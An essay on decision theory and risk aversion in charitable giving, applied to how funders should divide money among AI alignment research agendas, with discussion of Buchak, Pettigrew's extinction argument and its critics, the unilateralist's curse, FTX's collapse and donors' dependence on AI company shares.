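Buchak holds that rationality does not fix how much weight a person should give to the worse outcomes of a gamble. The best-known evidence on how people weigh them comes from choices the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Someone who maximises expected utility cannot make both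 choices, however they value the money. The p² rule allows both if the value of money is, for instance, its square root, because the rule reduces an outcome's weight more when its probability falls from 100% to 99% than when it falls from 11% to 10%.

Caution can also look reasonable when the benefits go to others. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao imagines a health official whose city has 1,000 people with a deadly disease. One treatment plan has a 50% chance of saving everyone and a 50% chance of saving nobody, while another is certain to save 400. In another case, a contestant playing for a malaria charity has won $50,000 and can risk it on a $1 million question that she has a 10% chance of answering correctly. Many people would save the 400 and keep the $50,000. Zhao accepts that these choices seem permissible but thinks they are mistaken.

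The standard axioms of expected utility don't rule out risk aversion. As Tarsney explains, they require a person who cares only about saving lives to maximise the average of some increasing function of the number saved. That function could be the square root, which would make her risk-averse, so a defender of risk neutrality needs a further argument.

Zhao argues that each decision belongs to a long series. If officials faced the disease case 100 times, the risky plan would save more people than the safe one in 97.2% of series. He concludes that nearly everyone would prefer a policy of always choosing the higher expected value, and that people should make each choice as part of the series they prefer. Under the p² rule, eight independent repetitions are enough to make the risky plan the preferred choice.

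A funder who uses the p² rule needs a far longer series of grants to prefer long shots. She would want about 100 independent grants before she chose a 10% chance of 120 units of good over a certain 10. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. He says 11 repetitions are enough for the p² rule to favour the gamble, but the correct number is over 300,000. The correction supports his main point, that risk aversion survives the long run when the stakes are high or few decisions remain. Risk aversion also survives when two options have the same expected value, so a cautious funder can go on splitting her money between equally good projects however many grants she makes.

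Alignment funders are unlikely to make as many independent bets as the argument needs. Projects in one agenda tend to fail together, so 100 grants may amount to only a few independent bets. Wilkinson adds that the argument depends on resolute choice, the principle that a person should stick to the best overall plan even when she would choose differently in a single case. Someone who rejects that principle can accept Zhao's claim about the series and still choose the safer option now.

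Snowden's argument against being cautious on behalf of others doesn't depend on results averaging out over the long run. It would remove the donor's reason to split her donation in the two-charity example, no matter how cautious she is with her own savings. In an earlier paper (2015), he accepted that short-term caution may still help a donor stay motivated to give.

Zhao's disease case gives a good reason to agree with Snowden. Suppose nobody knows in advance which 400 patients the safe plan would save. Each patient then has a 40% chance of survival under the safe plan and 50% under the risky one. Even a very cautious patient prefers the risky plan, because survival and death are the only possible outcomes for her. An official who chooses the safe plan therefore chooses the one that all 1,000 patients like less. If everyone knows which 400 would survive, those 400 will want the safe plan,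 but the other 600 will want the risky one.

The official could reply that she cares about the total, and that 1,000 deaths at once would be a disaster of a different kind. This view is coherent, but it is about how bad the whole outcome is, so she can't defend it by saying that the patients themselves dislike risk.

### Whose attitude to risk a giver should use

Buchak set out three options in 2023 for the attitude to risk a donor could use: her own, those of the people her money affects, or one that is correct for everybody. She left the choice open, though she thought many ways of making it would lead to caution. She also asked whether each donor should treat everyone else's giving as part of the background or whether donors should decide together. The background matters more to a donor who decides alone, because her own gift is small compared with everyone else's.

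According to Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024), Buchak argues that someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She puts the limit of reasonable caution roughly where the worse half of the possible outcomes counts five times as much as the better half, compared with three times under the p² rule. In a July 2026 talk, she connected choosing risks for other people with how to share benefits and burdens among them.

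Buchak concludes that decisions mainly affecting future people should be very cautious, because nobody knows those people's attitudes to risk. This would cover much of alignment funding. Mogensen objects that respecting people's attitudes to risk is different from being cautious about the total. In his example, two people with identical attitudes share a lottery, and the organiser can divide the prizes between them in two ways. Whichever ticket comes up, both divisions give the same total. Both people prefer the same division, but someone who cares only about how good the outcome is has no reason to prefer either.

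A funder who wants to respect other people's attitudes to risk should therefore look at the risks each person faces. Someone alive today either experiences an AI catastrophe or doesn't. If that is what they care about, they will prefer whatever makes the catastrophe least likely, however cautious they are, so their caution gives the funder no separate reason to spread her grants. The funder's own attitude to risk has the weakest claim to count, because other people bear the consequences.

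Future people are a harder case. Mogensen points out that we can use a person's attitude to risk to rank gambles only if she would exist in every outcome. If she never lives in some of the outcomes, we can't assign her a level of welfare in them, so we can't say how much the gamble is worth to her.

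## Whether the danger of catastrophe calls for risk aversion

The danger of an AI catastrophe can matter a great deal to how much money should go to alignment research instead of other good causes. In the simplest case, though, it doesn't affect how to divide that money among alignment projects. People insure their houses because a fire could ruin them, and an AI catastrophe would be far worse, but this comparison does not by itself show that an alignment funder should be risk-averse and hedge by backing several agendas.

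### Dividing the money when only two outcomes matter

Suppose a funder cares only about whether an AI catastrophe happens. There are two outcomes, worth u(bad) and u(good), and P is the chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Under Buchak's risk-weighted rule, the funder is certain of at least u(bad) and has a chance P of climbing to u(good), so a portfolio of grants is worth

u(bad) + r(P) × (u(good) − u(bad))

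The risk-averse funder's grants change P, the chance of the better outcome, but not the value of either outcome. As long as r(P), the weight she gives that chance, rises with P, her best portfolio is the one with the highest P. A risk-neutral funder, for whom r(P) = P, also wants the highest P, so the two choose the same portfolio however risk-averse the first is.

The earlier example of ten projects and two independent agendas illustrates this. Each project has a 20% chance of success if its agenda's assumption is true. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if every project fails and zero if at least one succeeds.

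| How likely the two assumptions are | What the table shows | All ten projects in the likelier agenda (either, if equal) | Five in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | 88.9% | 91.2% |
| 50% and 50% | Weight under the p² rule | 0.791 | 0.831 |
| 90% and 50% | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| 90% and 50% | Weight under the p² rule | 0.923 | 0.898 |

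Both funders spread their grants in the first case and concentrate them in the second. Caution gives a funder no reason to spread grants beyond those a risk-neutral funder already has.

Real futures have more than two possible levels of value, but the result still holds under two conditions. First, the funder's grants must change the chance of a catastrophe without changing how likely each future is given a catastrophe, or given none. Second, the chance of reaching any given level of value must be at least as high without a catastrophe as with one. Raising P then shifts probability from a worse lottery to a better one, so the portfolio with the highest P stochastically dominates the others.

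### What breaks the result

Alignment grants may well change which futures are likely if humanity survives. In *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris 2020), Greaves said that the course of history might depend on the values built into a very powerful AI. She thought those values would probably be harder to change than human ones, partly because AI systems don't tend to die as people do. Two futures in which humanity survives could therefore differ enormously.

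Suppose exactly one of two rival agendas rests on a true assumption, each is equally likely to be that one, and a funder has enough money to determine the outcome. If she puts everything into one agenda, she has an even chance of a complete success worth 100 or a catastrophe worth 0. If she splits her money, she is certain to get a partial success worth 40, in which people survive but their AI systems serve them badly. A risk-neutral funder backs one agenda, because the gamble's average value is 50, which is more than 40. A funder who uses the p² rule values the gamble at only 25, so she splits. The two funders disagree whenever the partial success is worth between 25 and 50.

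This disagreement arises only if the funder's money changes the odds a great deal. A small grant moves each probability only slightly, and r is almost a straight line over such a small change. The grant is then worth the sum of those changes, each multiplied by a fixed weight. If twice the money produces twice the change, even a very cautious donor should give everything to the project with the highest total. Her caution may change which project that is, but it gives her no reason to split her money between projects.

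The result also fails when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose a funder can back two projects, and two rival research agendas rest on assumptions of which exactly one is true. Each project has a 20% chance of success if its agenda's assumption is true and no chance otherwise. If agenda A's assumption is 60% likely to be true, two projects in A give a 21.6% chance of at least one success, while one project in each agenda gives 20%. A risk-averse funder who trusts the 60% figure backs two projects in A, just as a risk-neutral one does. But if she knows only that the figure lies between 40% and 80%, two projects in A might have as little as a 14.4% chance, while one in each agenda still has 20%. An ambiguity-averse funder who judges by the worst plausible figure therefore backs one project in each agenda.

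Grants also have side effects, such as training researchers or making today's AI products more honest, so outcomes differ in more than whether a catastrophe happens. A cautious funder might prefer a portfolio with steadier side benefits, but she should give up very little safety to get it. If avoiding a catastrophe is worth a million units and the side benefits can't exceed 10, a difference of one in 50,000 in the chance of a catastrophe outweighs them, provided that survival is at least as likely as not. Some side effects are already part of P. If a project speeds up dangerous AI, for example, the funder should subtract the added risk from the safety the project provides.

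### Insurance, steady gains and lottery tickets

Risk aversion can make a difference to whether the danger should draw money towards alignment in the first place. Buchak compares three kinds of programme. A steady-increase programme does a little good almost regardless of what else happens, as a charity that distributes bed nets might. Existential insurance lowers a small chance of something terrible, as a campaign against nuclear weapons might. An existential lottery ticket raises a small chance of something wonderful, and Buchak's examples include colonising Mars.

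In Buchak's example, the world can turn out bad (−100), neutral (0) or good (100). She leaves the starting probabilities open, so suppose the bad and good outcomes each have a 5% chance. The insurance moves 0.01 of probability from bad to neutral, the lottery ticket moves 0.01 from neutral to good, and the steady programme adds just over 1 unit to the neutral outcome. Each adds 1 unit of expected good.

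| Programme | Gain for a risk-neutral donor | Gain under the p² rule |
|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.91 |
| Steady increase | 1 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1 | 0.11 |

The insurance and the lottery ticket each add 100 units in 1% of cases, but the insurance adds them at the bottom of the range, where a cautious donor gives them the most weight, and the lottery ticket adds them at the top, where she gives them almost none. The insurance raises the chance of reaching at least the neutral level from 95% to 96%, and its weight from 0.9025 to 0.9216. The lottery ticket raises the chance of the good outcome from 5% to 6%, but its weight only from 0.0025 to 0.0036. Anyone who dislikes spread in the amount of good ranks the three options in this order, whether or not she follows Buchak's rule.

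A donor who likes risk reverses the order, so neither attitude puts the steady programme first. Buchak finds this surprising, because people often think caution favours the charity that is sure to help. If the steady programme also helps a little in the bad outcome, a donor who cares only about the worst case would choose it, since the insurance makes that outcome less likely but no better when it happens. In this example, though, a donor would have to raise probabilities to roughly the hundredth power to make the same choice.

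Ambiguity aversion is a better reason to prefer the steady programme. If nobody knows how much the insurance and the lottery ticket change the probabilities, an ambiguity-averse donor who is otherwise risk-neutral ranks the steady programme first and the other two equal. A donor who is averse to both risk and ambiguity has to weigh one against the other. For example, if the insurance might cut the chance of the bad outcome by as little as half a percentage point, a donor who uses the p² rule and the worst plausible figure values the insurance at 0.95, slightly less than the steady programme.

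Buchak's ranking holds only when the programmes do the same good on average, which is rarely true. Caution also has a limited effect on the comparison. The p² rule can at most double the value of insurance, and even a donor near the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable caution would rate insurance about two and a half times as good as the steady programme. So a funder who believes that alignment grants do 100 times as much good as bed nets needs no risk aversion to prefer them, and one who believes they do a hundredth as much should choose bed nets even if risk-averse.

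### Whether alignment research is insurance

Alignment research resembles insurance mainly in that it aims to make a terrible outcome less likely. But Buchak's definition of insurance also requires the outcome to be unlikely to begin with, and people disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is unlikely. If avoiding a catastrophe is worth 100 units, a grant that lowers its chance by one percentage point has an expected value of one unit.

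| Chance of catastrophe without the grant | Gain for a risk-neutral funder | Gain under the p² rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.21 |

A steady programme that adds 1 unit whatever happens is worth 1 in every row. Caution therefore favours alignment research if a catastrophe is unlikely and counts heavily against it if a catastrophe is almost certain. In the last row, survival is unlikely, and the grant offers a small chance of it. A very pessimistic funder who gives extra weight to bad outcomes should put less of her money into alignment than an equally pessimistic risk-neutral funder would.

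Under the p² rule, becoming more optimistic can make a given reduction in risk more valuable. After David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the risk from 40–50% to 5–8%, a one-point reduction would be worth about 1.9 units to him instead of 1.1. He might expect a grant to remove fewer points, however, since there are fewer left to remove.

The effect of risk aversion also depends on the kind of project. Work on stopping an AI system from seizing power is close to insurance, because it helps by preventing a terrible outcome. Work meant to turn a decent future into a superb one, perhaps by giving AI systems wiser values, helps when things are already going well, so a cautious funder should value it less than a risk-neutral funder would. This reasoning assumes that the catastrophe is the worst possible outcome, but if the catastrophe is human extinction, some futures in which people survive might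 be worse.

### When survival could be worse than extinction

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, takes this possibility to an alarming conclusion. He was arguing against longtermists, who think that improving humanity's long-run future is the most important use of spare resources. His argument has four premises:

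1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct theory of decision recommends, given some attitudes of the chooser's own and others that morality fixes.
2. The correct theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. In moral choices, a person should use her own probabilities and her own attitude to risk, if they are reasonable, but morality decides how good each outcome is.
4. In humanity's present situation, a moderately risk-averse person who chooses this way will rank hastening extinction above doing nothing, and doing nothing above preventing extinction.

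To support the last premise, Pettigrew imagines four futures. A unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy human life. In the long happy and long miserable futures, ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. He sets r(p) = p^1.5, which is milder than the p² rule. Someone with this attitude would be roughly indifferent between 35 units for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing.

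| Future | Value | Chance | Weight when r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 67 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a donor can give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount through peaceful means. The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. For a risk-neutral donor, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life, and those years would be less happy.

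For the cautious donor, the same gift subtracts about 9 million units, and a gift to the Quiet End Foundation adds about 9 million. The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, but she gives the happy future only about a fifth as much weight. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, and the added chance of the miserable future matters more to her.

That version of the argument applies only to risk-averse people. Pettigrew's other version replaces the third premise so that the conclusion applies to everyone. He imagines a climber who is leading seven others on one rope and must decide whether to go on, but can't consult them. All eight agree about the odds and about how bad an injury would be, but three would turn back and five would continue. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and that anyone whose choice could harm others should combine those people's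 attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to the more cautious. Since most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, even a risk-neutral donor might then have to prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism in the 2024 version of the paper, and does not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. Many readers will take the argument as evidence that at least one of its premises is false.

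### Whether respect for others requires this much caution

Mogensen's reply addresses the version of the argument that relies on other people's attitudes to risk. He objects that respecting those attitudes is different from being cautious about total welfare. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each possible future and then applies the combined attitude to risk, and Mogensen gives an example in which this ignores what the people concerned want.

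Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each have a welfare of 5. A coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both use the p² rule, so each values the flip at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep 5. But the flip is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11, so someone who applies the same rule to the total will flip the coin, against the wishes of both.

Pettigrew anticipated this kind of objection. He pointed out that anyone who maximises total welfare will sometimes override what everybody affected would prefer, because people's attitudes to risk differ. Mogensen accepts that maximising the total may be right, but argues that it can't be justified as respect for Afryea and Beom-seok.

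Pettigrew replied in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). According to Mogensen, Pettigrew distinguished the whole choice from the choice of a risk function. Morality might settle how good each outcome is and evidence might settle the probabilities, so the people affected would not need a say in either. But many attitudes to risk are reasonable, so a chooser has to justify hers to the people who will live with the results.

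Mogensen is not persuaded by the argument for extinction. If promoting good outcomes is the only source of moral reasons, and several attitudes to risk are equally reasonable ways of promoting them, there is no moral reason to favour the attitude of the people affected. A chooser who favours it must be relying on some other moral principle, such as respect, and under that principle she also should not flip the coin. Mogensen concludes that the argument may appeal only to people who reject the purely outcome-based ethics that Pettigrew set out to challenge.

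Respecting each person's attitude to risk also runs into the earlier problem of people who might never exist. One attempted solution is to evaluate the gamble for each possible population, given that it exists, and then apply the risk function again across populations. Mogensen describes a case, credited to Timothy Luke Williamson, in which one option is better than another only because it adds a person with a life worth living. Under the p² rule, this method values the option with the extra person at 4.56 and the other at 6.67.

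Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, find another problem with using future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a woman could have a child in her turbulent twenties, who would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up to be cautious. Or she could have a different child in her thirties, who would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. If she should follow the attitude of the child she has, then either choice turns out to be wrong, because the first child's caution favours the safe option and the second child's love of risk favours the gamble.

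They also doubt that the example of the climbers supports Pettigrew's principle. The leader may have to turn back simply because she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor knows nothing else about the patient's attitude to risk.

These replies are strong against the claim that everyone must be cautious about the future. They do not undermine Pettigrew's first version, because a donor who is herself risk-averse about the world does not need to adopt anyone else's attitude to risk.

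### Preventing the miserable futures instead

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical objection applies to both versions. Extinction is a roundabout way to prevent a long, miserable future, and a donor could instead work directly on the causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two interventions reduce the chance of misery equally, one that makes a middling or happy future more likely is better than one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk.

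In Pettigrew's example, the Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 but lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. A charity that shifted about 60% of that one-in-a-trillion probability from the miserable future to the middling one would do as much good by the cautious donor's standards, without making extinction any more likely.

Working for extinction could also increase the risk of misery. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and the founder of a movement advocating it does not expect to succeed. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that the alternatives would be violent or destructive and leave any survivors in a worse world. Pettigrew avoids this problem by stipulating that his foundation works peacefully and painlessly, but a real donor could not avoid it that way.

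Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that risk aversion weakens one common reason to delay extinction, that survivors might prevent suffering elsewhere. In their example, civilisations on two planets will both become utopias (worth 100 each) with 70% probability, or both become dystopias (−100 each). Humanity can end now, or it can wait for technology that has an even chance of preventing the other civilisation. Under the p² rule, the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so a cautious chooser would rather neither civilisation existed. Yet she values ending humanity now at −2 and waiting at −15.5. Waiting halves the chances of both dystopia and utopia, but under the p² rule this reduces the weight of utopia much more than the weight of dystopia.

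### How bad the worst futures would have to be

Pettigrew assumes that the miserable future is exactly as bad as the happy one is good. The table shows how bad the miserable future has to be, with his other numbers unchanged, before a donor should prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

| Donor's attitude | How bad the miserable future must be, compared with how good the happy one is |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 100 times as bad |
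| r(p) = p^1.5 | 41% as bad |
| r(p) = p² | 10% as bad |

If no future in which humanity survives is worse than extinction, preventing extinction stochastically dominates the alternatives, and every donor in the table should support it. The conclusion against preventing extinction therefore depends on how bad the worst future is as well as on risk aversion, and a risk-neutral donor could reach it too if she thought that future bad enough.

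The donor with r(p) = p^1.5 switches back to preventing extinction if art, science and other achievements add enough value to the happy future beyond its happiness. Pettigrew puts the switching point at about 2.5 times the original value, though his inputs imply about 2.9. Counting future artificial minds raises the stakes in both long futures, and Pettigrew thinks this would instead strengthen the cautious donor's preference for extinction.

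His result doesn't depend much on the chance of extinction, and holds even at the one in six that the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. It is less robust if both charities also improve whatever future people have. Suppose they double the chance of the long happy future and reduce the chance of the miserable one. The donor with r(p) = p^1.5 then switches to the Happy Future Fund after only a slight fall in the chance of the miserable future. With r(p) = p^1.7, she switches when the miserable future is about a fifth as likely as before. With r(p) = p², she still prefers extinction when the miserable future is a ninth as likely.

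An alignment funder can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding what counts as a catastrophe. If the definition includes permanent tyranny as well as extinction, research that makes both less likely still insures against the worst outcomes, and Buchak's ranking applies. For a cautious funder, the value of a project that prevents only extinction depends on what humanity's future would then be like.

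Risk aversion can also change how a funder divides her alignment money. Suppose one project lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, as the Happy Future Fund does. Another shifts a one-in-100-billion probability from the long miserable future to the middling one, perhaps by making it harder for a small group to use AI to seize permanent power. On Pettigrew's numbers, a risk-neutral funder values the first project at about a billion units and the second at 100 million. A risk-averse funder with r(p) = p^1.5 values the first at minus 9 million and the second at 150 million. The two funders prefer different projects, but if returns don't diminish, each should still give all her alignment money to the one she prefers.

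## Harm, ruin and tiny chances: where risk neutrality is strained

In most of the examples so far, a failed grant does nothing, so a funder who backs ten failures loses only money. But some failed grants leave the world worse off, and a funder who gambles her whole endowment can lose the ability to make more grants. Risk neutrality can also require her to give up a guaranteed benefit for a chance of a much larger one, even when that chance is so small that acting on it seems absurd.

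### Grants that do harm

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, an 88% chance of doing nothing and a 2% chance of doing 400 units of harm. A funder who counts every failure as zero values the project at 10 units. But its expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 0.02 × 400 = 2, so she should prefer a safe grant that does 3 units of good. If the chance of harm were above 2.5%, she should keep the money.

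Risk neutrality gives the right answer here as long as the funder includes the possible harm in her estimate, but she may never see that harm in her own record. If she makes 30 such grants, there is a 55% chance that none of them does any harm, and she will then probably conclude that each does about 10 units of good. A funder who uses Buchak's p² rule would value the project at about −15 units and refuse it.

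Alignment grants can do harm. A method that makes AI systems easier to control may also make them more useful, and so bring more capable systems sooner. Training on human feedback grew partly out of safety research and later helped turn language models into popular products, and people still disagree about whether it made the world safer. Researchers can also draw talented people away from better work, as Shlegeris complained about mechanistic interpretability. In the same exchange, he wished its researchers had been more careful in their claims about progress. Braun, who began the exchange by praising ambitious failures, made an exception for work likely to be actively harmful.

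Harm to a field's credibility is different, because it also affects projects that did not cause it. If each grant has an independent 2% chance of causing a scandal that discredits alignment research as a whole, a funder who makes one large grant runs a 2% risk, while one who divides the same money among 20 projects runs a 33% risk. Spreading grants raises the chance of at least one success, but here it also raises the chance of at least one disaster. The 33% figure assumes that a small project is as likely to cause a scandal as a large one, which may be too pessimistic. Karnofsky's advice to consider the worst plausible case is most useful for grants that carry this kind of risk.

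### When the most optimistic funder decides

A harmful project is more likely to go ahead if many funders can each pay for it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who could each start the same initiative on their own. They all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the initiative's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

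Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone will wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is 50% if four people can act and 82% if ten can. The person who overestimates the value most makes the decision for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

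The opposite happens when any one person can block an initiative, because the most pessimistic person then decides and the group rejects too many good ideas. A foundation that lets every panel member veto a grant has this problem, while a field with ten independent funders has the unilateralist's curse.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could each launch an initiative alone become less willing to do so until the group acts about as often as it should. They can share their evidence before deciding. If they can't, each can estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, that person should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

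*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Hits-based funders have a particular reason to resist the principle, since they look for good projects that others have turned down.

A funder can limit the principle to projects that could do serious harm. If the worst result is a wasted $50,000, the curse does the field very little harm. If a project might speed up dangerous AI, she could ask the applicant which funders have refused it, then ask those funders why. A refusal because the idea seemed unlikely to work is not evidence that it would do harm. But if three funders refused because they thought the project was dangerous, she should doubt her own estimate.

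### Double or nothing

The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, recorded in January 2022. Bankman-Fried agreed that someone who wants the greatest total welfare should be risk-neutral about it. Cowen then offered him a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried questioned whether a second Earth would double the value, but was willing to set that aside. Cowen asked what would be left if Bankman-Fried kept playing. Cowen reprinted the exchange in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

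A funder who takes the same gamble with money stakes everything she has on a 51% chance of doubling it. Each bet multiplies her expected money by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so ten bets in a row multiply it by 1.22. But she has to win all ten to have anything left, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or 0.12%. If she starts with $100 million, she ends up with $102 billion about once in 840 attempts and with nothing in all the others.

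Someone who values money linearly, so that twice the money is always twice as good, has reason to take every one of these bets, because each raises her expected money by 2%, however much she has already won. If she keeps betting indefinitely, she will almost certainly lose everything.

Diminishing returns to money give her a reason to refuse. The table uses the rates of diminishing returns from Tomasik's guesses about giving, described earlier. The last column shows the share of her money she should stake on each 51% bet if she can choose the amount.

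| Good done by 1,000 times the money | Chance of winning she needs before staking everything | Best share to stake on a 51% bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as much (no decline) | 50% | All of it |
| 500 times as much | 54% | 20% |
| 300 times as much | 56% | 11% |
| 32 times as much (square root) | 71% | 4% |

Even the slowest decline in the table rules out staking everything at 51%. She could still gamble part of her money, and a funder who always stakes the same fraction of what she has, short of all of it, never reaches zero.

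This protection is much weaker for a small donor, because returns diminish with the whole field's funding. Suppose she has $1 million, other donors have $1 billion, and the good done rises with the square root of the total. She should then keep staking everything on double-or-nothing bets until she has $128 million, which takes seven wins in a row and has a 0.9% chance of happening. A risk-neutral altruist has to accept this if the bets harm nobody and are unrelated to how other donors are faring.

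### What FTX shows about risk

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and all the staff of its Future Fund, which had funded AI safety among other causes, resigned. A note added to 80,000 Hours' interview from earlier that year, *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022), records both events. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, later published clarifications of his own views on diminishing returns and risk aversion. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, non-profits lost grants the fund had promised and they had counted on, and some had to return grants they had already received. A court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

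FTX's collapse is poor evidence against hits-based giving, because the Future Fund's grants did not cause it. It isn't a clean test of risk-neutral investing either. Bankman-Fried was gambling with other people's money as well as his own, and a risk-neutral altruist has to count their losses. He may also have misjudged the odds. The forecaster Nate Silver, who interviewed him for a book, told Fortune (2024) that Bankman-Fried was "terrible at risk assessment" and willing to gamble everything. A person with both traits would probably be ruined whatever theory of choice he held.

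The collapse does show that losing a double-or-nothing bet can do harm beyond the lost stake. Staff had taken jobs that no longer had funding, and the scandal damaged the reputation of causes Bankman-Fried supported. The 51% bet lowers the expected good, even for someone who values money linearly, if losing does additional harm worth more than about 4% of the stake. A large donor's ruin could easily do that much harm to the people who depend on her.

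The other lesson is for the charities and grantmakers that receive donations. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, thinks that large grantmakers should have paid for investigations of Bankman-Fried and of their own main donors, however awkward that would have been. This is easier to say now that the fraud is known, but an investigation costs little compared with the sums such donors promise.

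### How boldly an altruist should invest

Grants and investments expose a funder to risk in different ways. If she splits her money equally across ten independent double-or-nothing bets, each with a 51% chance of winning, and makes them all at once, her expected money rises by only 2%, but her chance of losing everything is 0.08%. Making ten independent grants is like this, because each draws on its own part of the budget. Keeping a whole endowment in one company year after year is closer to staking everything on ten bets in a row, since a single collapse wipes out the endowment and all its earlier gains. A funder can therefore be risk-neutral about grants without being committed to holding all her wealth in a single stock.

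There is still a good case for altruists to take more investment risk than other people do. Risky assets tend to have higher average returns, which benefits investors who mind risk less. For a small donor, each extra dollar given also does almost as much good as the last. And if one cause runs out of good uses for money, a donor can switch to another more easily than someone spending on their own comfort can find new uses for it.

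The main objection is that a donor's wealth tends to rise and fall with that of other donors. Suppose ten donors have $10 million each for the same cause, and the good done is the square root of their total in millions. Each can keep cash or invest in a young company that is equally likely to triple in value or fail.

| What the ten donors do | Average total | Average good done |
|---|---|---|
| All keep cash | $100 million | 10.0 |
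| Each buys a different company, with independent results | $150 million | 12.1 |
| All buy the same company | $150 million | 8.7 |

Each donor's own prospects are identical in the last two rows, so she can't tell whether she is taking a sensible risk without knowing what the others hold. Ordinary shareholdings fall somewhere between the two rows, because most companies lose value together in a bad year. A donor who wants to help the cause should worry less about how widely her own wealth might vary than about being poor at the same time as its other supporters. If the other nine have all bought one company, she can do the most good by holding something different.

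Successful donors may be bad judges of how much risk to take. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bankman-Fried said that people trying to help the world would probably be over-represented among the most successful, and perhaps the least successful, because they mind risk less. If so, the donors with the most money are often people whose concentrated bets happened to pay off, and we hear little from those who made similar bets and lost.

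### Alignment donors and AI companies

Many donors to alignment research are in the last row of that table. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that their wealth depends heavily on AI. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI owns about 26% of the company, a stake that Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued at roughly $130 billion in October. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public.

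Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) cites an estimate that its charitable commitments were worth $156 billion on the first day of trading, counting a new company fund, shares that employees have pledged and the company's matching gifts. Four days later the share price had fallen from about $95 to $87.64, and the same commitments were worth $144 billion. The estimate leaves out the seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's filing describes that promise as voluntary and revocable.

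The company fund's value could swing even more than the share price. The fund holds 5% of the company, and Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. If the share price rose 50% to $124.50 and the board added the 2%, the fund would more than double, from about $70 billion at the listing price to about $148 billion.

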